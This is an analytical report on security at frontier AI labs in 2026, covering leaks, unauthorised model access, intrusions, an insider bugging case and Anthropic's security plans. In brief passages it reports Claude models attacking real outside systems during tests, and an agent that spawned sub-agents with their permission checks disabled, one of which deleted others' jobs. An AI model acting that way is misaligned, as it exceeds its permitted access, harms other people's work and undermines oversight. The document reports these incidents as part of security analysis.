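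There is little evidence that haste caused the leaks, although Anthropic was preparing a major launch and updating Claude Code at the same time. Roy Paz suggested to Nolan that someone had taken a shortcut, but Anthropic denied it, and the CMS setting may have been wrong long before the rush to launch Mythos. Launches do put pressure on weight security, because engineers have to install a new model on many machines, and staff who can't get their work done ask for exceptions. The March leaks don't show how Anthropic handles those requests.

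The most encouraging part of the episode was that Anthropic replied within nine minutes to the report about old CMS versions. Responding that fast would help during a theft of weights, which should take days or weeks because of the cap on outbound data. But Anthropic would first have to know about the theft. Outsiders alerted it to both leaks in March, which a thief copying weights would not do. Anthropic has logs and decoys for detecting thieves, but neither leak tested them, because a stranger who reads a public database or downloads a public package has no reason to go near a decoy.

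The largest difference between the March leaks and a theft of weights is that the leaks involved no attacker. Anthropic put the material where anyone could get it. The leaks are evidence about misconfigurations. They are much weaker evidence about whether Anthropic can stop a criminal group that has taken over an engineer's laptop, and they have almost no bearing on whether an employee with access to the weights could steal them.

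### An illustrative calculation

Bayes' rule can show how much a leak should change someone's mind. It multiplies the initial odds that a claim is true by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Here the claim is that Anthropic's weights were weakly protected, meaning that a competent criminal group could have copied them. All the numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured them.

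Suppose someone thought before the leaks that there was a 20 percent chance the weights were weakly protected, which is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. Suppose also that a leak like the one from the CMS is 1.5 times as likely at a company with weakly protected weights as at other companies. The new odds are 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.375, which is a probability of 0.375 / 1.375, or about 27 percent. The table continues the calculation.

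| Evidence and assumption | Odds | Chance of weak protection |
|---|---|---|
| Before the leaks | 0.25 | 20% |
| CMS leak, ratio 1.5 | 0.375 | 27% |
| Both leaks, ratio 1.5 each, independent | 0.5625 | 36% |
| Both leaks, with a shared cause | about 0.42 | 29% |
| CMS leak alone, ratio 3 | 0.75 | 43% |

The 36 percent figure assumes the leaks were independent, so that someone who already knew how well Anthropic protected its weights would not expect the Claude Code leak any more after hearing about the CMS leak. This is hard to believe because both leaks happened at the same company within five days, and in both cases a default went unchecked and no final check caught the result. Claude Code had also leaked in February 2025, so a repeat was fairly likely however well Anthropic protected its weights. More people were probably also watching the company for mistakes after 26 March.

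A simple example shows how a shared cause changes the numbers. Suppose half of all AI companies are careless about what they publish, and 30 percent of the careless companies protect their weights weakly, compared with 10 percent of the careful ones. The overall share is still 20 percent. Suppose also that a careless company is six times as likely as a careful one to have any particular leak.

After the CMS leak, the chance that Anthropic is sloppy rises from 50 to 86 percent, and the chance of weak protection rises to 27 percent, as before. After the Claude Code leak, the first rises to 97 percent, but the second only to 29 percent. In this model, the chance of weak protection can never go above 30 percent, however many packages Anthropic publishes by mistake, because even certainty that the company is sloppy about publishing wouldn't settle whether it is also sloppy about weights.

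The choice of likelihood ratio matters more than the number of leaks. Someone who thinks the CMS leak was three times as likely under weak protection should put the probability of weak protection at 43 percent, which is higher than two independent leaks would justify at a ratio of 1.5 each.

A ratio of 3 would be hard to defend, however, because it assumes that companies with well-protected weights rarely make such mistakes. If three-quarters of weakly protected companies leak something like this over a few years, a ratio of 3 means that only a quarter of well-protected ones do, while a ratio of 1.5 means that half do. Half seems closer to the truth, since Fortune's first article on the CMS leak listed similar lapses at Apple and Google, and OpenAI has had one too. In July 2024 an engineer pointed out that the Mac version of ChatGPT stored users' conversations unencrypted, according to Fortune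 (2024). If Anthropic had neglected its website in order to protect its weights, the ratio could even be below 1.

With a likelihood ratio of 1.5 or less, a person's final estimate depends mostly on their initial one. At a ratio of 1.5, the CMS leak should move someone who began at 50 percent to 60 percent, and someone who began at 20 percent to about 27 percent. Direct evidence, such as the disputed security reviews that reportedly placed Anthropic at or just below RAND's SL3, should count for much more.

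### How AI companies have lost weights and secrets

The best-known losses before March 2026 did not begin with a website setting or a packaging mistake.

| Case | What got out | Route |
|---|---|---|
| Google, 2022 to 2023 | Over 2,000 pages on AI chips and supercomputers | An employee uploaded them to a personal account |
| OpenAI, early 2023 | Technical details from staff discussions | An intruder got into the internal messaging systems |
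| Meta, March 2023 | The weights of LLaMA | Someone shared a model meant only for approved researchers |
| Mistral, January 2024 | Compressed weights of an older model | A customer's employee posted them |

Meta announced its language model LLaMA in February 2023 and let researchers download the weights if it approved their applications. Someone then posted a download link on the anonymous forum 4chan, and CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* reported that it spread quickly. Somebody proposed adding a link to Meta's GitHub page. Meta acknowledged that some people had tried to get around the approval process but defended its way of releasing the model. The U.S. Senate's *Hawley Meta LLAMA Letter* (2023), written after the weights became public, contrasted Meta's approach with keeping the model under central control and asked how Meta had assessed the risk.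 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, warned that every widely distributed model gave people another chance to discover a dangerous ability.

The Mistral leak began when a user called "Miqu Dev" posted an unfamiliar model on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. It did unusually well on tests, and people soon suspected that it came from Mistral. VentureBeat reported that the company's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed this and blamed "an over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer. Mistral had watermarked the copy, which may have helped to identify it but did not stop anyone from using it. Mensch seems to have taken the loss lightly. He apparently left a comment suggesting that the poster "might consider attribution", rather than demanding that they remove the files.

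In both cases the developer gave outsiders the weights and then lost control of what those outsiders did with them. Anthropic does not appear to have taken that risk with the companies that got early access to Mythos. It gave them usage credits, which suggests that they sent requests to the model and did not receive its weights. The cloud providers that run Claude are a closer parallel because they have copies of the weights on their machines, though under far stricter controls than Meta had over the researchers who received its weights.

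The intrusion at OpenAI supports the argument that separate systems can protect weights. According to The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), the hacker read an online forum where employees discussed the company's latest technology, but did not get into the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its AI. The separation did not protect the technical details in the forum. OpenAI told its staff about the intrusion in April 2023, and the public learned of it from a newspaper about 15 months later.

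The Google case involved an employee with legitimate access, Linwei Ding, an engineer who worked on the software for Google's AI data centres. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he copied confidential files for about a year while becoming involved with two technology companies in China, one of which he was founding. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. The indictment alleged that he had disguised the transfers so that Google's monitoring software missed them, according to the department's 2024 summary, *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*.

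A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The espionage counts required proof that he intended or knew that his actions would benefit a foreign government. In August the judge found too little evidence of this and overturned the espionage convictions, but let the theft convictions stand, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Each theft count carried up to ten years in prison. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, reported that Ding was sentenced to one year minus a day in prison, two years of supervised release, and nearly $190,000 in restitution. He is appealing, and the State Department has imposed sanctions on his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company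 sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

Ding's case is a warning for Anthropic, whose security standard does not cover the threat from employees with access to the systems that process weights. Google had monitoring software and extensive security experience, yet Ding, whose job gave him access, copied its secrets for months. He did not take weights, though, and stealing them would have involved far more data.

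Four cases are too few to estimate how often each route leads to a loss, and they are not a representative sample. The public knows about the two weight leaks because people posted the files online for anyone to download, while a government that stole weights would have good reason to keep the theft secret.

### Why Mythos made the weights a bigger target

The risk of theft also depends on how many people are trying to steal the weights. After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* argued that the incentives to steal the company's weights "just went up significantly". The columnist disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic, but the point hardly flatters the company. It is also hard to dispute, since Anthropic had already said that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major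 operating system and web browser.

The number of groups trying to steal the weights may matter more than the March leaks. If twice as many capable groups try, the risk roughly doubles even if the protection stays the same. In the illustrative calculation, the CMS leak raised the chance of weak protection by only about a third. A more valuable model also attracts stronger attackers, including states, which Anthropic's standard covers only in part.

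The extra incentive may not last. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Platformer that in about six months openly available models would match the leading ones at finding bugs. If he was right, Mythos's weights were most worth stealing in the months just after the announcement, before a criminal could download something similar for free.

Attackers could also target the software flaws that the model has found. The journalist Kelsey Piper pointed out that Anthropic now had powerful ways to exploit almost every well-known software project. A description of an unfixed flaw is short, like the Mythos draft, so a cap on outbound data would not protect it, and someone could expose it by putting it in the wrong place. The March leaks are therefore better evidence about the security of these descriptions than about the security of the weights, although Anthropic presumably handles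 the descriptions more carefully than blog posts.

### What outsiders cannot check

Anthropic has not published how many people can access the weights, how many exceptions it has granted or how its simulated attacks ended. Outsiders could settle much of this argument with those details. Anthropic also removed an entire appendix, including its title, and part of a footnote about two-person approval from the *Risk Report*, citing public safety. The appendix comes just before the description of weight security, so it may concern the same subject.

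Some secrecy is sensible because a thief could also read the report. But it leaves the public to judge the security of the weights by what it can see, which in March 2026 was a website and a software package.

Anthropic's published statements about its security are cautious. It wrote that its security programme "attempts to implement" several layers of defence and that it had tried to align the programme broadly with recognised standards such as ISO 27001. An auditor who checks a company against such a standard mainly confirms that it has sound procedures and follows them. This is useful, but it does not show that the company could keep out a determined criminal group.

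A month before the CMS leak, Anthropic had already written that defending the weights against sophisticated insiders and states with new attack methods would take security investments "beyond what we've currently achieved". The leaks are therefore not needed as evidence that its defenses fell short against the most capable attackers.

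## April to October 2026: later breaches at Anthropic and OpenAI

Neither of the March leaks involved an attacker, but over the following months outsiders tried to break into Anthropic and OpenAI, and some succeeded.

### April: outsiders use Mythos Preview

On 21 April 2026, Bloomberg reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Claude Mythos Preview since 7 April, the day Anthropic announced that only selected companies could test the model (Reuters, *Anthropic's Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports*, 2026). Bloomberg relied on one person familiar with the matter, but it also saw screenshots and a live demonstration (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model*, 2026).

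One member of the forum worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models and therefore had a login. The group guessed the new model's location from the way Anthropic had named and stored earlier ones, which it knew about because hackers had recently breached Mercor, a company that makes training data for AI developers. According to Tom's Hardware, those hackers had got in through LiteLLM, a third-party open-source tool. A weakness in LiteLLM had thus helped the group find Anthropic's most closely restricted model, although Anthropic ran neither LiteLLM nor Mercor.

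If this account is right, the contractor's login probably should not have worked for Mythos, because someone with permission to use the model would not have needed to guess its address. The system apparently checked that the login was genuine but not whether its owner was allowed to use Mythos, so the only barrier for someone with a valid login was not knowing the unannounced address. The Mythos draft had been exposed in much the same way in March.

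Anthropic said it was "investigating a report claiming unauthorized access" through "one of our third-party vendor environments". According to *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*, the company told CBS News that it had found no breach outside the vendor's environment and no compromise of its own systems. It does not appear to have published the results of its investigation. Bloomberg's source also claimed that the group could use other unreleased Anthropic models. Anthropic neither confirmed nor denied this in its statement.

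The group could use the model but did not obtain its weights. Even so, Anthropic could not take back the answers the model had already given. In two weeks, a hostile group could have searched widely used software for flaws and kept the results. The selected companies were supposed to get a head start over attackers, but this group started using the model on the same day they did.

According to Bloomberg, the group did not use the model for hacking, reportedly to avoid detection. Monitoring for misuse cannot distinguish an unauthorised user who asks only harmless questions from any other customer, so Anthropic could have caught this group only by noticing who was sending the requests. Anthropic's statement referred to "a report", which suggests that the company learned of the access from Bloomberg, as it had learned of the website leak from Fortune.

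### Whether the April access was inevitable

David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Fortune that such a leak "was bound to happen". He reasoned that thousands of people at the selected companies probably had access, and that each new company made it more likely that someone would let in an outsider (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, 2026).

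The arithmetic supports him if the numbers are anything like that. Suppose 3,000 people could use the model and each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of letting an outsider in. The chance that none of them would is 0.999 multiplied by itself 3,000 times, or about 5 percent, so a leak would be 95 percent likely. With 100 people it would be about 10 percent likely. (Both the 3,000 and the 1 in 1,000 are invented for the example.)

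But the outsiders got in with the login of someone at a contractor, not through any of those companies, and CBS News reported that Anthropic works with only a small number of such suppliers. The case is therefore weak evidence for Lindner's argument about large numbers. It suggests that one badly controlled system can matter more than the number of partners with access. That reflects worse on Anthropic, because the company could have prevented the problem without turning away any partners.

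Pia Hüsch, a research fellow at the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, also thought that breaches are to some extent unavoidable. According to techyes' *Anthropic claude mythos breach humiliation*, she said that no company is ever completely secure and that people are often the weakest link, though she saw some luck in this case. The article attributed the access to insider knowledge and a lucky guess. The guess may have needed less luck than that implies, because anyone who knows a company's naming pattern has only a few possibilities to try and can try them all unless something limits the attempts.

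The security companies that commented blamed the way Anthropic had restricted the model. Ram Varadarajan, who runs Acalvio Technologies, told SiliconANGLE that "access controls are a policy, not an architecture and policies fail." That is too sweeping, since a server that checks every request against a list of permitted users is architecture. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* argued more narrowly that Anthropic had relied on suppliers' environments where it needed technical controls. Tim Mackey of Black Duck Software thought Anthropic's marketing had effectively challenged people to get in. He may be right about the group's motive, since it reportedly did nothing harmful with the model.

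Lindner also argued that if "some random Discord online forum" could get access, China already had it. A capable state could certainly have bought or stolen the same Mercor data, and it would have had more ways to recruit a contractor. But someone in this group already had a login, a large advantage that most outsiders lack, however well funded. Lindner's conclusion is a reasonable worry for Anthropic to plan around, but it is not evidence that China had used the model.

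### July: three researchers get into OpenAI with Claude's help

Hacktron, a small security firm in India, broke into OpenAI on 25 July 2026. Its researchers wrote that they had "chained two critical vulnerabilities to compromise multiple OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts", as quoted in Slashdot's *Gemini Breached Three Outside Systems, and Claude-Using Researchers Breached OpenAI* (2026). Chaining means using one flaw to make the next one exploitable. The researchers used Claude, a competitor's model, and needed less than 72 hours, according to CBS News' *AI security experts say they used Claude to hack ChatGPT*.

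That headline is a little misleading, because the researchers took over accounts and did not alter or copy the model behind ChatGPT. Hacktron said it had reached OpenAI's internal code repository before it reported the flaws, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic's Claude helped cybersecurity researchers breach OpenAI* (2026). Employees may have connected ChatGPT to the repository, as many businesses do so that it can answer questions about their code. Whoever controlled an employee's account could then have read whatever that employee had let ChatGPT read. This explanation is a guess, but the risk exists at any company whose staff give an AI assistant access to their files.

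An internal repository can be a much more valuable target than the Claude Code package that Anthropic published by mistake in March, because it may include unpublished methods for training models. How much a thief could have gained in this case depends on which parts of the repository the accounts could open. The researchers reported the flaws to OpenAI, and the case became public in mid-September, about eight weeks after the intrusion.

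A second CBS News report, *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*, treated the case as a sign of how vulnerable frontier developers are. It is also a sign that attackers need fewer people than they used to. RAND's 2024 estimates assumed that a small team could do only so much. If three people with a commercial AI model can find and combine two critical flaws in three days, a developer that is safe from small teams by those estimates may no longer be. Hacktron's researchers were security professionals, though, so the case says less about what amateurs could do. (AI models were also breaking into places without being asked to. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) described how Claude models attacked outside organisations' systems in July, apparently taking them for part of an exercise.)

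### October: Cathedral's agents enter Anthropic's business systems

In October 2026, AI agents belonging to Cathedral, a new cybersecurity company, got into systems that Anthropic used for sales, human resources and IT. The agents exploited flaws in other companies' business software and took less than 12 hours, as Abdullahi (2026) reported in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*. Cathedral was working under Anthropic's bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find and report security flaws. The Washington Post made the intrusion public on 26 October after seeing a draft of Cathedral's report.

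The agents reached meeting transcripts, details of salaries and job offers, and messages on Slack, the chat service Anthropic's employees use. Some of the messages discussed advanced AI models, according to the Chinese news site Ifeng (2026), which summarised the Post's article. Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had entered a "limited set" of systems, which also held business contacts at customers and partners and some basic user account records. It said they had not reached source code, model weights or customers' conversations with Claude.

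That list leaves out know-how, so "no source code and no weights" is a narrower assurance than it sounds. Employees who discuss a model on Slack may mention what worked in training and what failed, and a competitor could use this without seeing the code. OpenAI had the same problem in 2023, when a hacker read its staff's discussions. Neither Cathedral nor Anthropic has said that the agents found such information.

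Anthropic added that Cathedral had first spent several days trying to break into Anthropic's own software and had failed, so the 12 hours cover only the approach that worked. Anthropic can fairly take some credit for the delay, but a few lost days would hardly matter to an attacker who then found another way in.

Cathedral's report called the result a "wake-up call for every company in America", because flaws in ordinary business software had been enough to get into one of the most advanced companies. Alex Stamos, chief information security officer of the AI coding company Cognition, reviewed the report at the Post's request. He thought the researchers had found significant problems and that Anthropic could have managed its outside software better. But he also called the risk from connecting such software to company systems a huge problem for everyone, according to Crónica Viva's *EEUU* (2026).

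Business software of this kind is useful because it connects to other systems. A sales tool that can read the calendar, the customer list and the chat messages saves its users a lot of copying, but anyone who takes over the tool can read them too. The company that buys the tool cannot repair a flaw in it and may not know about one. It can limit what the tool is allowed to read, and it can switch the tool off, as Anthropic did until the suppliers confirmed their repairs.

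An Anthropic employee had complained about this a month earlier, when he resigned publicly in September. He accused the company of handling dangerous technology irresponsibly and gave its reliance on conventional business software as one example, according to Ifeng. Holden Karnofsky had worried in February that Anthropic was neglecting the duller side of security, which includes managing suppliers' software.

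### The dispute over severity and the bounty rules

Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating what the intrusion meant for national security. It also said Cathedral had not fully followed the bounty programme's rules or disclosed everything it did inside Anthropic's systems. Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to data to the absolute minimum, in line with good practice in security research.

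These statements do not quite contradict each other, because researchers can open very few files and still leave some of their steps out of the report. The omission would matter a good deal, because a company needs to know everywhere an intruder went, if only to check that they left nothing behind.

In defence of its monitoring, Anthropic said that its systems had flagged some of Cathedral's activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it had cut off the access the same day. That is much better than in April, when outsiders used Mythos Preview for two weeks. But "some" implies that the monitoring missed the rest, so Anthropic depended partly on Cathedral to tell it what had happened. Anthropic also said it had no evidence that anyone else had exploited the flaws, though its monitoring might have missed a more careful intruder.

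Both companies had reasons to slant their accounts of the intrusion. Cathedral sells AI-based security to the US government and businesses, so breaking into Anthropic was good publicity. Its founders had worked for the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's now-defunct cost-cutting body. One of them, Gavin Kliger, later became the Pentagon's chief data officer and was reportedly involved in its dispute with Anthropic (Yildirim, 2026, *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic*). Anthropic had little to gain from agreeing that the intrusion was serious.

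Kliger's history is a reason for caution about Cathedral's conclusions, but the main facts do not depend on Cathedral's honesty. Anthropic confirmed what kinds of systems the researchers had entered, closed the route they had used and informed federal officials. Stamos, who has no obvious stake in the dispute, judged the findings real.

The argument about national security is harder to assess. An unnamed senior official in the Trump administration told the Post that the report had alarmed people in government. The official reasoned that if a few young people at a start-up could do this so quickly, foreign competitors might soon be able to do the same. The official also said that three federal agencies had recently signed contracts as Cathedral customers.

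The official's inference is sound for what Cathedral reached. A foreign intelligence service would very much want salary records and internal messages, which show who works on what and who might be unhappy with their pay. It could use them to choose an employee to approach or to write a convincing message to one. The inference is much weaker for model weights, since Cathedral did not show that anyone could get from the sales software to the machines that hold them. If the report implied such a path, Anthropic was probably right that Cathedral overstated the danger, but losing this information about staff is still serious.

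### October: the recording device at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found a recording device plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. It was wrapped in toilet paper, and OpenAI determined that someone had installed it about two days earlier. The FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer on 9 October, and prosecutors charged him with using or trying to use a device to intercept spoken communications. Ifeng reported that he pleaded not guilty on 6 November. He faces up to five years in prison and a $250,000 fine if convicted.

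The engineer, a Saudi national, had worked at OpenAI since July 2025. The room had no camera when the device was placed there, but cameras elsewhere showed him near the room about half a dozen times in September, although he was not authorized to use it, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). OpenAI then installed a camera in the room, which prosecutors say filmed him entering and looking behind the television on 5 October. They also say that he left a bag in another room that day, and that OpenAI's security staff found a similar device in the bag with his wallet and identification, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026).

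OpenAI fired the engineer but said it had "no indications" that he had improperly accessed or copied model weights, source code or customer data. This does not settle whether he obtained any conversations. OpenAI could not simply play back the device's contents because they were encrypted.

The complaint does not explain why he might have wanted the recordings. At a later bail hearing, prosecutors said he had planned to fly to Saudi Arabia, according to ABC News's *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room planned to fly* (2026). They also alleged that a member of the Saudi royal family had been recruiting him by text message for a job on a planned AI project. The judge ordered him held until trial on 19 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026).

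Prosecutors cited those contacts as reasons to think he might flee. The contacts are much weaker evidence that he was collecting secrets for Saudi Arabia, since an engineer can discuss a job back home without spying for his next employer. Yildirim wrote in late October that the FBI was looking into whether the engineer had meant to offer information to the Saudi government, but the only charge he answered in November was about the device. His lawyer called the allegations "wholly out of character" and said the one-way ticket was prepaid (Forlini, 2026, *Lawyer of arrested OpenAI engineer says allegations are 'wholly out of character'*). The defence also disputed that he was likely to flee.

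If the allegations are true, the method bypassed almost all the protections developers use for model weights. Limits on outbound data do not stop someone from carrying a small device out of the building, and two-person approval applies only to files. People speak at roughly 150 words a minute, so ten hours of meetings would produce about 90,000 words, the length of a book. Executives discuss which projects are working, what the next model can do and when it will be ready, though they are unlikely to read out training code. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues had warned that know-how could escape through conversations, but they were thinking mainly of employees who talk too much.

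OpenAI handled this case better than Anthropic had handled the forum users in April. Its staff found the device within about two days and gave themselves time to identify a suspect before confronting anyone. The weak point came earlier, when an employee who had no reason to be in the executive conference room was apparently able to walk in.

### How the later cases compare with the March leaks

| Case | What was within reach | Route | Confirmed loss | How the developer found out |
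|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April | Use of Mythos Preview | A contractor's login and a location guessed with Mercor's data | None confirmed by Anthropic; Bloomberg reported two weeks of use | Apparently from Bloomberg |
| OpenAI, July | Employees' ChatGPT accounts and, by Hacktron's account, internal code | Two software flaws, exploited with Claude's help | No known loss beyond what the researchers saw | The researchers reported it |
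| OpenAI, September to October | Talks in an executive conference room | A hidden recorder, allegedly an employee's | None confirmed | Staff found the device |
| Anthropic, October | Internal messages, salaries, business contacts and account records | Flaws in suppliers' business software | Researchers' access to some of this data | Partly its own monitoring, partly Cathedral's report |

In March, commentators mostly worried that a company that had misconfigured a website would misconfigure other systems too. The later cases only modestly support that worry. The contractor's login that gave access to the wrong model may have been misconfigured, but the other cases began with software flaws or, allegedly, with a dishonest employee.

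The later breaches support the worry about suppliers much more clearly. Both intrusions at Anthropic came through another company, and the April one involved a chain of several. In March Anthropic had used its suppliers' tools badly, but in October the suppliers' software itself was flawed. Even a perfectly careful customer would have had those flaws, though it might have let the software read less.

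People were the other weak point. The forum needed a member with a contractor's login, and prosecutors say OpenAI's engineer needed only a building pass. RAND's experts had agreed about insiders, though they agreed on little else, and the events of 2026 give them no reason to change that view.

No report of these four cases describes a theft of model weights. That is only mildly reassuring, because none of the people involved is known to have tried to steal any. The forum's members wanted to use Mythos, and the microphone in another case could not have copied weights. Hacktron and Cathedral were researchers who reported what they had found, and Cathedral says it deliberately touched as little as possible. A thief who had reached the same internal code or messages would have had good reason to keep going.

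## How security plans and reporting duties changed after the leak

Anthropic published a list of security goals, its Frontier Safety Roadmap, in February 2026, before the CMS leak. It revised the goals several times during the year and explained each revision in a dated note, but never mentioned the March leaks. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which Anthropic posted on 31 August, opens with incidents that came to light over the summer, in which Claude models gained access to real computer systems during tests. The changes came after the leak, but neither document suggests that the leak caused them.

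### Two experimental projects

The Roadmap's first security deadline was 1 April. By then Anthropic wanted to have started one to three "moonshot" projects, ambitious research to prepare for attacks by the world's best-resourced groups. On 2 April, a week after Fortune revealed the leak, Anthropic announced that two were under way. The timing was a coincidence, because Anthropic had set the deadline on 19 February, as its archive of *Previous goals* shows.

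In the first project, Anthropic would build a very small prototype of how it might work under extreme security. Staff would use an isolated network, reachable from outside only through a few limited connections that Anthropic calls "green lines". The machines would have similarly strong physical security. RAND asks for this kind of isolation only at SL5. The main unknown is how much the isolation would slow people down. AI researchers constantly install outside software, move data between machines and check on experiments from home, all of which is harder on an isolated network. With a prototype, a company can measure the delay before it rebuilds everything.

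The second project is now called inference verification. Inference means running a finished model to get answers, and the project aims to check that each answer came from a particular set of weights. Anthropic worries that sophisticated attackers might alter a model after training, either to sabotage its work or to make the model serve their own goals. An altered model could write subtly flawed code for Anthropic's engineers while its answers looked normal.

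Anthropic has not described its method in the Roadmap. One possible method is to keep a trusted copy of the weights on a separate machine and rerun a sample of requests there. Given the same request and random choices, unaltered weights should produce almost exactly the same text as the trusted copy, while altered weights will eventually produce a different word.

Verification does not prevent theft, because a thief who copies the weights leaves the originals unchanged and every answer still passes the check. But it could help detect one kind of theft. A cap on outbound data has to let the model's answers through, so an intruder who controlled the servers might hide pieces of the weights inside them. A checker that compared each answer with what the model should have written would have a good chance of detecting this.

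Anthropic's February list of candidate projects also included continuously vetting staff in high-risk jobs and having even researchers use the models through an API, so that they never handle the raw weights. Anthropic also considered studying confidential computing, which uses hardware to protect data while a machine processes it, and identifying its most valuable algorithmic secrets to give them extra protection. These ideas address the risks from dishonest employees, cloud providers' staff and leaked know-how more directly than the two projects it chose. Anthropic may be pursuing some of these ideas outside the Roadmap.

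### Hardening first, isolation later

On 5 May Anthropic postponed the first phase of the isolation project, an inventory of the necessary components with rough costs and timelines, from 15 May to 30 September. It wanted the staff to work on a different goal, "Leveling up across the board", which covers a long list of improvements to its internal systems. It reasoned that security depends on the weakest link, so a company has to get many small things right. It also said that early discussions had made it sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years, when powerful AI might arrive.

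The decision looks sensible in hindsight. Cathedral's agents got into Anthropic in October through flaws in ordinary business software, and an isolated research network would not have kept them out of the sales and personnel systems. The decision also fits Holden Karnofsky's worry about the "unsexy" side of security. But it delays protection against states. Anthropic thinks its models might be able to do the work of large teams of top researchers as soon as early 2027. By its own estimates, the models most worth stealing could exist before a network isolated enough to protect them.

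Anthropic reported on both projects on 19 October. For the isolation project, it had built prototype environments and run real workloads in them to see how much they reduced productivity. It had also drawn up the inventory and begun adding the listed controls to its working systems. It had done little about the matching physical security because it prioritized other work. For the second project, it had a prototype that checks outputs on the systems serving its users. Along the way, it had started signing all internal traffic of model outputs, which means attaching a code that no longer matches if anyone changes the text. The signing had caught one extremely rare and harmless error.

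Anthropic judged that it had "broadly achieved" both goals. Williams and Freund had warned that the company would grade its own progress, and this judgment is a fair example, because physical security was explicitly part of the first goal. Anthropic also did not publish how much slower the work became, the figure other developers would most want. The harmless error is decent evidence that signing detects accidental corruption, but not much evidence of how well it works against an attacker who has the signing key.

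Anthropic now plans to run some of its inference systems in isolated environments soon, so the doubts it expressed in May might apply mainly to research. This would make sense because an inference server needs to do little more than receive requests and send answers, while researchers need many kinds of access.

The October update also added goals for the physical security of data centres and for "platform security". Anthropic explained that it was building its own data centres and using more bare-metal machines, which it runs without a cloud provider's software in between. This should reduce its dependence on Amazon, Google and Microsoft, the subject of Oliver Habryka's complaint in 2025. But Anthropic also has to do more of the security work that those companies used to do. It aims to complete a strong majority of the improvements on its list by 1 July 2027.

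Anthropic also aims, by 1 January 2027, to keep central records of all critical AI development and have AI search them for signs of theft, sabotage or suspicious insiders. It counts its own AI models as possible insiders.

### The August 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic's second *Risk Report*, published on 14 August, runs to 186 pages and covers events up to 15 July. It almost certainly includes the company's own account of how outsiders used Claude Mythos Preview in April. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic received an outside tip that month and confirmed that a few contractors at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key. They used it to reach models unrelated to their work. They could reach models this way for several weeks, including Mythos Preview for about two of them. Anthropic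 contained the problem within 90 minutes of hearing about it. The contractors did not get any weights or customer data.

Anthropic's account matches Bloomberg's story on the month, the model, the two weeks and the supplier's environment, but differs slightly on how the contractors got in. Bloomberg's source described a contractor's login and a guessed location, while Anthropic described a software flaw and a key. Both could be true of different steps. Anthropic also confirmed that the contractors had reached more than one model, a question it had left open in April. Mythos Preview was running in the supplier's environment without the filters that block help with biological weapons, so the users had a less guarded model than the early coverage suggested.

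The same report revealed a much larger gap. From May 2025 to April 2026, those filters did not run on any traffic from the platforms where outside workers rate and test Claude's answers. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Someone had applied a setting meant for internal use, which turned off both the blocking and the logging of anything the filters would have flagged. Anthropic later had a Claude model search the stored conversations. Excluding work by Anthropic's own teams and deliberate testing, the search found 62 suspicious transcripts, and staff who read them found no clear misuse.

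In the argument about the March leaks, critics had suspected that Anthropic also had wrong settings in places nobody could see. It did have one at the time, in a control central to its ASL-3 protections, and it had been there since the company first released models with those protections. The filters are separate from weight security, so the case does not show that the weights were exposed, but it is better evidence about Anthropic's hidden systems than any blog draft. Anthropic itself wrote that the discovery implied "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". It also raised its assessment of the risk its models had posed in February from very low to low.

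In a third incident, closer to the weights, an employee whose use of AI was not being logged gave a Claude agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. Old instructions caused the agent to start other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of these deleted a large number of other people's jobs. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that the incident was discovered only because of the deletion. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but has no monitoring record to confirm this. It has since added controls that would probably have blocked the agents, but its monitoring still does not cover every employee or all use of the sensitive machines.

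Anthropic's plan for securing model weights had changed little since February. The company covered and excluded the same kinds of attackers, but added that no frontier developer can currently stop the ones it excludes. It listed the same ten controls, but redacted its caveats on six of them without indicating which six.

Anthropic gave three reasons why theft is becoming harder to stop. It keeps adding computers at providers whose security is uneven. Attackers benefit from better models faster than defences improve. And as developers make it harder to misuse or imitate a model through its API, stealing the weights becomes more attractive by comparison. The last reason implies that better safeguards increase the pressure on security, but only from groups that could plausibly steal the weights instead. Most people blocked by a filter won't try to do that.

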